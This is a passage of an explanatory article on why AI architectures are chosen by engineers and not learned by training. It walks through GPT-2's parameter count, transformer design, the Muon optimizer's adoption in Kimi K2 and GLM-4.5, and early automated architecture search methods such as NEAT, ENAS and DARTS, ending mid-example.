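# Why engineers fix the architecture of AI systems, and what changes if that design work is automated

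## What does an AI system learn, and what is decided for it?

Most AI systems today, including the language models behind chatbots, are artificial neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that the program multiplies by and adds are the network's parameters, or weights, and training sets them by repeated correction on large amounts of data. The network's architecture is the form of the calculation (which operations there are, how they connect and how large they are). Researchers choose the architecture before training, which does not change it, and they also choose the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They develop both by proposing designs, testing them at small scale and enlarging the ones that do well. AI systems have begun to take over parts of that work, so it matters which parts of a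 system are learned and which are chosen.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is small enough to count through by hand. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) describes four sizes of it. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters (the paper gives 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected). Current models are thousands of times larger but recognisably related. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that uses GPT-2, partly because GPT-2's architecture resembles that of GPT-4 and later models.

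### How training sets the parameters

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are close to an even guess. For each prediction, the training program computes a loss, here the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. An even guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and certainty in the right token gives zero.

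Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For each parameter the program works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that one number went up slightly while all the others stayed put. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. Then every parameter moves a small step against its slope:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the list of parameters, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After enough steps on enough text, a list of random numbers becomes a model that writes passable English. The rule changes only the values in w, not the length of the list or the place of each number in the calculation.

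A model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Engineers therefore keep some text out of training and also measure the average loss on that text, which is called the validation loss.

### Inside a transformer layer

GPT-2 uses a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The program first looks up a vector, a row of 768 numbers, for each token in the text, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same form but different parameters.

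The first half of a layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. A token's query, compared with the keys of the tokens before it, gives a score for each of them, and the token receives a blend of their values in proportion to the scores. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

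Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of one key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, softmax would end up in a region where its slopes are close to zero and training stalls. Each layer of GPT-2 small runs twelve of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers. A mask blocks every token from receiving anything from later tokens, because the model has to predict those.

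The second half is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a simple curved function (the activation function) and shrinks the result back to 768.

Both halves have a residual connection around them, which means the layer adds each half's output to the vector that went in instead of replacing it. A token's vector therefore accumulates corrections as it passes through the layers. Small normalisation steps keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the program compares the final vector with the vocabulary's vectors and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

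### Counting GPT-2 small

Five choices set the architecture of this GPT-2 model: 12 layers, 12 attention heads, a width of 768, a context of 1,024 tokens (the longest text it can take in at once) and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, calculated the number of parameters from these choices and checked the total against the released model.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
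|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary vectors | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 768² + 4 × 768 | 2,362,368 |
| Feed-forward block, one layer | 8 × 768² + 5 × 768 | 4,722,432 |
| Normalisation, one layer | 4 × 768 | 3,072 |
| Twelve layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Whole model | | 124,439,808 |

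Almost a third of the model's parameters are in its vocabulary table, and the feed-forward blocks hold twice as many parameters as attention does. Doubling the model's width makes its layers about four times as large. Changing the number of heads at a fixed width does not affect the total: twelve heads of 64 numbers and six heads of 128 need matrices of exactly the same size, although they compute different things. The total also depends on choices outside the five. Designers chose to make the feed-forward block expand by a factor of four and to use one vocabulary table for both input and output. With two separate tables, the model would have 163 million parameters.

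People chose far fewer numbers than the 124 million that the model learned. Hugging Face's software library documentation, *GPT-2*, lists 26 settings for the model, five of which concern an optional add-on that plain text generation never uses. The library keeps the settings separate from the weights, so a user who loads only the settings gets a network of the right shape filled with random numbers. Much larger models have equally short descriptions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the shape of a Korean model with 688 billion parameters in one table row, which includes its 61 layers, 64 heads and width of 7,168. This comparison somewhat understates the human share, because a setting such as "12 layers" means something only once people have written the code for a layer, and the list of settings doesn't include that work.

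### What people choose

The count above depends on the model's architecture, and laboratories still disagree about architectural details. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares Solar Open, another Korean model, with four others of its generation: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. All five are transformers, but the activation function was the only component they all shared. A model's size can depend on practical limits. Solar Open's developers had 480 processors and three months to train on 20 trillion tokens, and they chose roughly 100 billion parameters because they could train a model of that size within those limits.

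A hyperparameter is any setting that a person or a search program chooses before training. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) divides hyperparameters into those that set the architecture, such as the number of layers, those that control the optimisation, such as the learning rate, and those that discourage memorising. Some hyperparameters are therefore also part of the architecture. Dropout is in the third group, and in GPT-2 it switches off a random tenth of the signals at certain points during training. Radford and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each GPT-2 model by hand for the best predictions on a held-out 5% of the text.

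The training algorithm consists of the objective, which for GPT-2 is to predict the next token, and the update rule, or optimizer. In practice the update rule is more complicated than the one-line formula above. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, an update rule that uses running averages of past slopes. They also varied the learning rate by a formula that raises it linearly for the first 4,000 steps, after which it falls with the inverse square root of the step number.

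People also choose the data. OpenAI's team collected the pages behind links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that some reader had found them worthwhile. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had about eight million documents. The team also built the vocabulary from data, and fixed it before gradient descent began. They used a procedure that merges frequent sequences of characters into tokens. At first it used up vocabulary slots on separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the researchers added a rule against merging letters with punctuation.

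The last part that engineers choose is the software around the finished model. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and separate code picks one. Cho and colleagues let users of their tool adjust the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities without changing the model's weights. The code nearly always picks the most likely token at a low temperature, but often picks others at a high one.

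### Two nested loops

The learned part depends on the chosen part, and people judge the chosen part by what it allows the network to learn. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, wrote this dependence down as one optimisation problem inside another:

a∗ = argmin over a in A of L_val(w∗(a), a)

where w∗(a) = argmin over w of L_train(w, a)

The letter a stands for one design, and A for the set of designs being considered, called the search space. As before, w is the list of parameters. L_train is the loss on the training data, and L_val is the loss on the validation data, which is not used to train the parameters. "Argmin" means the value that makes the quantity after it as small as possible. So w∗(a) is the set of parameters that gives design a its lowest training loss, and a∗ is the design whose trained parameters give the lowest validation loss. The second line is the inner loop, which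 gradient descent runs. The first line is the outer loop, which a group of researchers carried out for GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues give a toy example in which the design is a single number, a, and the parameter is a single number, w. The losses are L_train = (w − a)² and L_val = aw − 2a + 1. Training sets w = a, which makes the training loss zero. Substituting w = a into the validation loss gives a² − 2a + 1, or (a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1, so the solution is a = 1, w = 1. The pair a = 2, w = −2 has a validation loss of −7, lower than the solution's zero, but it is not a valid solution because training a design with a = 2 gives w = 2. The outer loop can choose only the design, so it has to use the parameters that training produces for that design.

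Shukla and colleagues point out that a bigger network can always fit its training set more closely, down to the noise. An outer loop that chose designs by training loss would therefore favour those that memorise, so the two lines use different data.

Real training stops before it reaches the lowest point of the training loss, which is how the formula defines w∗(a). Radford and colleagues reported that all four GPT-2 models were still improving on held-out text when training stopped. This is why the learning rate matters a great deal. If training did reach the lowest point, the learning rate would hardly matter, because any competent optimizer would end up with an equally good result. For a large model, w∗(a) is best read as the parameters that a particular training run reaches on a particular budget, so a has to include the optimizer and its settings as well as the architecture.

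### Cases near the line

Some components make the division look less sharp. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). A.X K2 has 256 such experts in a layer and uses 8 per token, plus one that every token passes through. That allows about 410 trillion selections in a single layer, and learned parameters determine which one a token gets. In this sense the path through the network depends on the data. But people chose both the number of experts and how many each token uses. A.X K2's developers raised the number of experts from 192 in its predecessor, and other laboratories have chosen different numbers. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3 and 384 for Kimi-K2, and *The Capability Convergence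 Hypothesis* (2026) gives 896 for Kimi K3, with 16 in use at a time.

Routing does not have to be learned. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few layers assign experts using a predefined hash function, a fixed rule that maps each token's number in the vocabulary to particular experts. Later layers choose experts using learned scores. A diagram of the network would show experts and a router in both places, so a reader could not tell from the diagram alone whether a component was learned or fixed in advance.

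Gates are a milder version of the same idea. A gate multiplies a signal by a factor, often between zero and one, that the network computes from its input. A factor near zero cuts the connection for that input. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model with gates on its attention. Kimi K3 goes further by letting a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers through attention scores, so the strength of the links between layers also varies with the text. Training can close a gate or weaken a link that the designers included, but it cannot add new ones.

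Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little. By 1971, researchers were already building eight-layer networks with the group method of data handling, a Soviet technique, and using a separate validation set to remove surplus units. Of the cases in this group, pruning comes closest to learned architecture, because the data determines the final structure. But pruning can only remove parts, so the result is always part of the network that people designed at the start. People also set the test that a unit has to pass.

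A model can also learn from its prompt, the text that a user supplies. Radford and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could attempt translation, summarising and question answering "without any parameter or architecture modification". On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 small was right 46% of the time with no training on the task. A few examples in the prompt can change what a model does as thoroughly as a round of training might, so it is fair to call this learning. The examples change the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its answer, but they leave the weights as they were. Those values last only as long as the text is in the context, which in GPT-2 is limited to 1,024 tokens.

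### When an AI system writes the code for the next one

A language model that works as an agent can write, as text, a new architecture and the script to train it. Another program saves that text to a file and runs it, which creates a second network with its own random starting parameters and its own training run. The network that wrote the code keeps the same layers and weights. Even automated searches usually start afresh. Once Liu and colleagues had found a good design, they discarded the weights from the search and trained the design from scratch.

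Suppose the agent could edit its own files. If it changed the width in GPT-2 small's configuration from 768 to 1,024, the program would fail to load the stored matrices because they would no longer fit. If it changed the number of heads from twelve to six, the model would still load, because the number of heads does not affect the size of any matrix. But training had tuned those matrices for heads of 64 numbers, so merging the heads in pairs would make the attention scores wrong and the predictions much worse. Either altered design would need more training to be useful. Some methods change a network partway through training, which eases this restriction. An agent that only writes code gets a better architecture only when the next model arrives, after someone has paid for another training run.

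## Why do engineers, and not training, choose the architecture?

Gradient descent can set GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters because each can change by a tiny amount, but it can't set the number of layers this way because that number changes only in whole steps. This obstacle is mathematical, while the others are mostly matters of money and time. Comparing designs takes whole training runs, and cheap runs don't reliably predict the results of expensive ones. Existing chips are also better suited to existing designs, and a laboratory that gets a large run wrong may be unable to pay for another.

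### No slope between 12 layers and 13

A network must have a whole number of layers. Going from 12 to 13 adds about 7 million parameters to GPT-2 small at once, and no slope measured at 12 layers predicts the larger model's loss after training. Swapping one activation function for another also happens with no intermediate steps. Nearly all the settings that *Kimi K2* (2025) lists for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices: 61 layers, 64 attention heads, 384 experts with 8 in use per token, and no grouping of experts.

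This can't be the main reason that people choose the architecture. Researchers can replace a choice between operations with an adjustable blend of them, which restores a slope. People also hand-tune continuous settings. The learning rate can take any positive value, yet OpenAI's team tuned it by hand for GPT-2. The final validation loss does have a slope with respect to the learning rate, but calculating it exactly means tracing the learning rate's effect through every step of a complete training run.

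### The price of one comparison

One sweep of backpropagation gives the inner loop 124 million slopes. The outer loop gets far less information from its compute, because a full training run yields one result for one design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports typical training times for small models. A model with 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight AI chips, and one with 3 billion took about three days on sixteen.

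Suppose a team has ten design choices, with three options for each. That gives 59,049 possible designs. Training all of them at 1.2 billion parameters would take about 7.6 million chip-hours, and the best design would still be almost 900 times smaller than Kimi K2.

Engineers can rarely repeat the outer loop at full size. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a newly formed team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months. Such a run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and most projects can do only one at full length, so most ideas are never tested at that length. The team stopped two pilot runs after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, then trained the final model on 11.8 trillion. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team changed the data and the training settings together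 each time, so we can't tell from the scores how much any single change contributed.

### What small models predict

Laboratories save money by testing designs on small models, so they need those models to predict how large ones will perform. Even at the same size, a gain found in one codebase may not carry over to another. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were minor (such as a different activation function), made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using.

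Bugs in the rebuilt versions could explain such a result, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Poor settings could also explain it, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which had reached a loss of 2.40 against the standard model's 2.18. Zhao and colleagues counted 23 that still underperformed.

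The best architecture can also change with model size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) found this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, where they trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a product of automated search, beat the ordinary transformer by 66.2 to 65.3 on a set of language-understanding tests when both had under 100 million parameters, but lost by 78.3 to 81.5 at two to three billion. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, improved by only 2.7% on a measure of prediction between two sizes, while the ordinary transformer improved by 8.4%.

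Those models are old, but Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They first trained the unchanged 1.2-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores varied by chance. Relative to that variation, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference. When 19 changes are tested at once, at least one is likely to appear to help by chance, and only two of the six improvements remained significant after a statistical correction for this. One of the two, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalisation steps. At 3 billion parameters, its training collapsed in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other, Softpick, sets weak attention weights to exactly zero. It still beat the unchanged model at the larger size but fell from first place to sixth among the ten designs that finished.

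The small test predicted whether a change would help or hurt better than it predicted how the changes would rank. At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training still beat the unchanged model, and both known failures that finished still did worse than it. This is evidence in favour of small tests, but the larger comparison used only one run of the unchanged model, and an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were.

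The choice of measure also affects which design looks better. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each token independently raised validation loss by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on twelve benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. In the summer of 2025, two Chinese laboratories made opposite decisions about attention heads, partly because they used different measures. Moonshot found that doubling the heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2% but would have raised the computation needed to run Kimi K2 on long texts by 83%, so it kept the smaller number. Zhipu AI gave its model proportionally many more heads. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the extra heads did not improve training loss but consistently raised scores on reasoning benchmarks.

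Small tests can also lead engineers to reject good ideas. Two of Zhao and colleagues' clear failures were hyper-connections, which widen the residual path into several parallel streams, and attention residuals, the adjustable links to earlier layers. Leading models now use related designs: DeepSeek-V4 has a form of hyper-connections, and Kimi K3 has a form of attention residuals. The tested version of hyper-connections lacked part of the original mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether it failed because of the test's small scale or the implementation.

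### Chips and software

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer is a plausible example. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one token at a time, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. During training, a transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to do many multiplications in parallel. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, attributes the transformer's success to this fit with the hardware, not to any theoretical advantage of attention.

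Once a design becomes dominant, chip makers tune new chips to it, so rival designs look worse in speed tests. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock in transformers and hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it as a whole. Nobody can rerun history with different chips, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Software can help some unusual architectures run efficiently on existing hardware. *Kimi Linear* describes layers with a fixed-size memory, like that of a recurrent network, and an algorithm that processes text in chunks to keep GPUs busy. The paper reports that this design beats full attention in fair comparisons. An unusual design needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation quickly on a particular chip. Writing them has been slow specialist work, but that is changing. According to Kimi's launch post (2026),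 an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in that model's development.

### Few untested changes at a time

A team that can afford only one full-length run has good reason to start from a design that already worked. Kimi K2 closely follows DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, with the same 61 layers, type of attention and 8 active experts per token. Its developer, Moonshot, raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, halved the attention heads from 128 to 64, made some smaller adjustments and used a different optimizer. A.X K2 matches Kimi K2 in layers, heads and width. A familiar shape also lets engineers reuse software, which is probably another reason these designs are so similar.

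Laboratories sometimes change a lot at once, but they seem to limit the number of untested changes in their largest run. According to its model card, DeepSeek-V4 kept its predecessor's system of experts but introduced new attention, new residual connections and a new optimizer. Kimi K3 looks like an even bigger change from Kimi K2, but Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear with one new component. Moonshot had released Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, the year before.

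### How Muon got into Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

A laboratory proposes designs, codes them, tries them in small training runs, evaluates the results, selects which designs to keep and scales them up. When something breaks, it often returns to an earlier step. The optimizer Muon went through all of these steps in public. Muon is an update rule, not an architecture, but researchers test both in much the same way.

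The proposal came from Keller Jordan and other participants in a hobby contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model the size of GPT-2 small to a set validation loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole weight matrix as one object:

M ← μM + G

W ← W − η · NS(M)

Here W is one weight matrix, G holds the current slopes for it, and M is a running accumulation of past slopes, with μ (often 0.95) setting how slowly old ones fade. NS is Newton–Schulz, a short series of matrix multiplications. Like any matrix, M can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and S lists how strongly M acts along each. Newton–Schulz returns roughly UVᵀ, which sets all those strengths close to one. If M has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a plain step would move W almost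 entirely along the first. After Newton–Schulz both count about equally, so the model also learns from directions that would otherwise have little effect next to a few dominant ones.

Writing the code and training a small model took little time, because a speedrun takes minutes. Muon set a new record in October 2024. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of more than 30% in learning per token, for less than 3% extra running time. Many papers claim to beat Adam after tuning it badly. A public contest is also a fairly strict test, because a speedrunner who found better settings for Adam could have taken the record back. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying, about published optimizer results, that he only trusts speedruns.

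None of this showed that Muon would work on a large model. Moonshot tried it next on a model with 16 billion parameters, and *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that it needed about half of Adam's computation. The team had to make two changes:

W ← W − η · (0.2 · √max(n, m) · NS(M) + λW)

For a matrix with n rows and m columns, the factor 0.2 · √max(n, m) keeps step sizes consistent across matrices of different shapes. The term λW, called weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that none grows too large.

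Muon was also harder than Adam to run on large clusters. Adam can update each number wherever it is stored, but Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix, and large training runs split matrices across many chips. *Dion* (2025) examined the case of a model with 405 billion parameters. In theory Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation, but the existing software made chips repeat one another's work. NVIDIA has since adapted its training library to Muon. This was a small case of the hardware lottery, and it was overcome because enough engineers thought the gain was worth the work.

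Moonshot then chose Muon for Kimi K2 and found a new problem in a trial with 53 billion parameters. Attention scores, the numbers that go into softmax, quickly passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. The team's fix, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head after every update and, if it is above 100, shrinks that head's query and key weights. A score is a query multiplied by a key, so if the highest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings it down to 100. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. The highest scores reached the limit early in the run and settled below it after about 30% of the steps.

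Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, nine months after the speedrun record. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, followed within weeks. It also used Muon, but its developers controlled the attention scores by normalising queries and keys. Moonshot could not use that method for Kimi K2 because K2's type of attention never forms the complete keys when the model is running.

QK-Clip also needed changes to work in a different model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model in which attention heads share keys. In early experiments, QK-Clip kept shrinking the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports another side effect, stated in its title. In 2024, Muon's inventors left open whether it helps with the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, and the evidence reviewed in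 *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) was still mixed.

### What has become of the 2017 design

Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their architectures, so open models give the best view of current practice. Most parts of the original transformer now have replacements.

| Part | Transformer of 2017 | Open models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
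| Feed-forward block | One per layer, used by every token | Many experts, few in use: 8 of 160 in GLM-4.5, 16 of 896 in Kimi K3 |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Shared between heads (GLM-4.5) or compressed (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4) |
| Reach of attention | The whole available text | At most 2,048 selected positions in Kimi K3.1 Pro's attention layers |
| Mixing of tokens | Attention in every layer | Recurrent-style memory in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers |
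| Position of a token | A vector added at the start | Rotation of queries and keys (GLM-4.5), or no explicit marking (Kimi K3) |
| Residual connection | Plain addition | Parallel streams (DeepSeek-V4) or selective links to earlier layers (Kimi K3) |
| Optimizer | Adam | Muon for most weight matrices |

Most of these changes make a model more efficient to run. Ordinary attention stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent-style layer keeps a summary of fixed size. That summary loses detail, so designers keep some attention layers. The model DeepSeek-V4 uses compression instead, and *DeepSeek-V4* puts its memory for keys and values at roughly 2% of what a common established design needs. Raschka identifies attention residuals as the only new component in Kimi K3 that isn't meant to improve efficiency. They improve results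 slightly but consistently, and add about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model.

Laboratories borrow heavily from one another's designs. When Moonshot updated Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it kept the 69 recurrent-style layers and gave the other 24 a type of sparse attention that DeepSeek had developed. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's recurrent-style layers with DeepSeek's parallel residual streams. Borrowing saves a laboratory the expense of a large comparison test that another company has already run.

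The overall plan has lasted. These models are still tall stacks of two-part layers, with attention in at least some layers and a residual path throughout, and they learn to predict text by gradient descent. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) still lists the architecture type as "Transformer". The plan may have lasted because it is very good, but the effect Hooker describes and the habit of reusing proven designs would have preserved it even if a better plan existed.

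### What cheaper research would change

Cheaper computation would improve the evidence immediately. Zhao and colleagues wanted to repeat their tests of four promising changes but could not afford the eight extra runs, which would have taken about 1,000 chip-hours in total. Cheaper programming would help unusual designs run at a competitive speed, although the chips take longer to replace.

The gap between small tests and large models is harder to close. If full-size runs became ten times cheaper, a laboratory could test today's largest run several times before committing to it. But if it spent the saving on a model ten times larger, it would again have one attempt and only smaller models to learn from. Competition pushes laboratories towards the larger model, so the gap may persist at the frontier even as it disappears for everyone else.

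Lower prices would not let gradient descent choose between 12 layers and 13, because there is no slope between them for it to follow. But a program that proposes complete designs, trains them and compares the results doesn't need a slope.

An outer loop can optimise a criterion for what counts as a better design, but the criterion has to come from outside the loop. *No Second Run* found that scores taken straight after pre-training did not preserve the ranking of models after further training. Someone had to decide to measure how much each intermediate version could still gain, which the paper did by fine-tuning those versions briefly.

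These obstacles do not, however, require a person to choose the individual designs. Researchers have made these choices because 59,049 designs are too many to train, and having an experienced engineer guess which five to try has taken fewer resources than any other way of narrowing them down.

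## What did automated search find before language models made the proposals?

Long before language models could write training code, researchers used simpler programs to search for better designs. Some made random changes to networks and kept the changes that helped. Others trained one network to describe another, or blended several operations together so that gradient descent could choose between them. A few of the results are used in today's leading models, but most are not. Researchers disagreed about how much of the success came from the searches rather than the people who set them up.

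### Evolving small networks

In neuroevolution, a program keeps a population of neural networks, scores each one on a task, drops some and makes altered copies of others. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) traces the idea to 1989, when Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to propose architectures and backpropagation to train them.

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced the best-known method, NEAT, which evolves a network's structure and weights together. NEAT starts with networks that connect inputs directly to outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection. When a unit is inserted, the connection into it gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the insertion changes the network's output only slightly.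 Each new connection gets a serial number, which lets the program match the parts two networks share when it combines them. New structures usually do badly until their weights have adapted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species to keep new structures from competing directly with the whole population.

This worked well on small control problems, such as balancing poles on a moving cart. But evolution produces only one score for each network it tries, which is too little information to set millions of weights efficiently. Later researchers mostly returned to the 1989 arrangement, using gradient descent to set the weights and evolution only to choose the architecture.

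### The three parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide neural architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. A search space for GPT-2 small might allow three depths, three widths and three numbers of heads, for a total of 27 designs. The search strategy is the method for choosing which design to try next. The program could pick at random, alter the best design so far or follow a learned rule. The performance estimate is a measure of how good a design is. A full training run gives the most reliable estimate, and most of the field's later work went into finding estimates that need less computation.

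People choose the search space, and a well-chosen space makes the search much easier. The choice also limits what the search can find, and Elsken and colleagues warn that this human bias may rule out building blocks that nobody has thought of. Many searches were narrowed further to the design of a small module, or cell, which people then stacked in a fixed pattern to make the whole network. Elsken and colleagues cite an estimate that searching for cells was seven times faster than searching for whole networks. People still had to decide how many cells to use and how to connect them.

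### A network that proposes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made automated architecture search a mainstream research topic. Zoph and Le, who worked at Google, tested their method mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Image networks at the time consisted mostly of convolutions, which slide small filters across an image and record how well each patch matches.

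A small recurrent network, the controller, generated each design as a sequence of choices. For each layer it chose a filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers to take input from. The filter choices alone give 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ designs for a network with 15 layers. Another program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward was the cube of that accuracy.

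Such choices have no slopes, so Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward:

θ ← θ + η · (1/m) Σₖ (Rₖ − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₖₜ)

Here θ is the list of the controller's parameters and η is its learning rate. The controller proposes m networks at a time, Rₖ is the reward for network k, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. P(aₖₜ) is the probability the controller gave to its t-th choice for network k, given its earlier choices for that network. If a network's reward is 0.80 when the average is 0.75, the update makes every choice in its design a little more likely, while a reward of 0.70 would make them all less likely. The controller needs a great many results because it can't tell from one which choices raised or lowered the reward.

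The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at once on 800 GPUs. Sources differ on how long this took. A later survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, but *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28 days. The longer figure is probably right, because Zoph and Le co-wrote the 2018 paper. That is 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days.

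The best network had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best human design had an error of 3.46%, so the search roughly matched the experts. Zoph and Le also helped the search by fixing the two places where the network could shrink the image and grouping the layers into blocks of three, and they tuned the winning network's learning rate afterwards.

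They also searched for a recurrent cell for language modelling, using Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Researchers scored such models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 62 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 62 words. The new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model.

### One set of weights for every candidate

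Most of the computation went into training thousands of networks and then throwing their weights away. Pham and colleagues avoided this with ENAS, a method that treats all the candidates as parts of one large network. The large network contains every operation and connection the search space allows, and each candidate is a selection of them. If two candidates both send the output of unit 2 to unit 3, they use the same weight matrix for that connection. A candidate can therefore start with weights trained by earlier candidates.

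ENAS alternates between two phases. First it trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using designs that the controller samples. Then it freezes those weights and trains the controller, whose reward is each design's accuracy on a small batch of validation data. When the search ends, it samples several designs and trains the best one from scratch. Each search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU. The recurrent cell it selected from nearly 10¹⁶ possible designs reached a perplexity of 55.8. On CIFAR-10, ENAS had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a cell that had taken 450 GPUs three or four days to find.

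The method assumes that a design that performs well with shared weights will also perform well with weights trained for it alone. Researchers later challenged that assumption.

### DARTS: choosing by gradient descent

ENAS still learned from rewards. DARTS, the method behind the two-line formula for nested loops, gets slopes for the design itself. Where a network has to use one of several operations, Liu and colleagues run all of them and blend the results:

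ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

The input is x, o(x) is the result of one operation, and ō(x) is the blend. Each operation has an adjustable score α. Softmax turns the scores into the weights p, and backpropagation can compute a slope for each score.

Take a single connection with three possible operations: pass the input on unchanged, square it, or output zero. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 4. The three results are 2, 4 and 0. All the scores start at zero, so each operation has a weight of one third and the blend is 2. Let the loss be half the squared error. The slope for each score is then the error (2 − 4 = −2) times the operation's weight, times the difference between its result and the blend:

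- unchanged: −2 × ⅓ × (2 − 2) = 0
- square: −2 × ⅓ × (4 − 2) = −4/3
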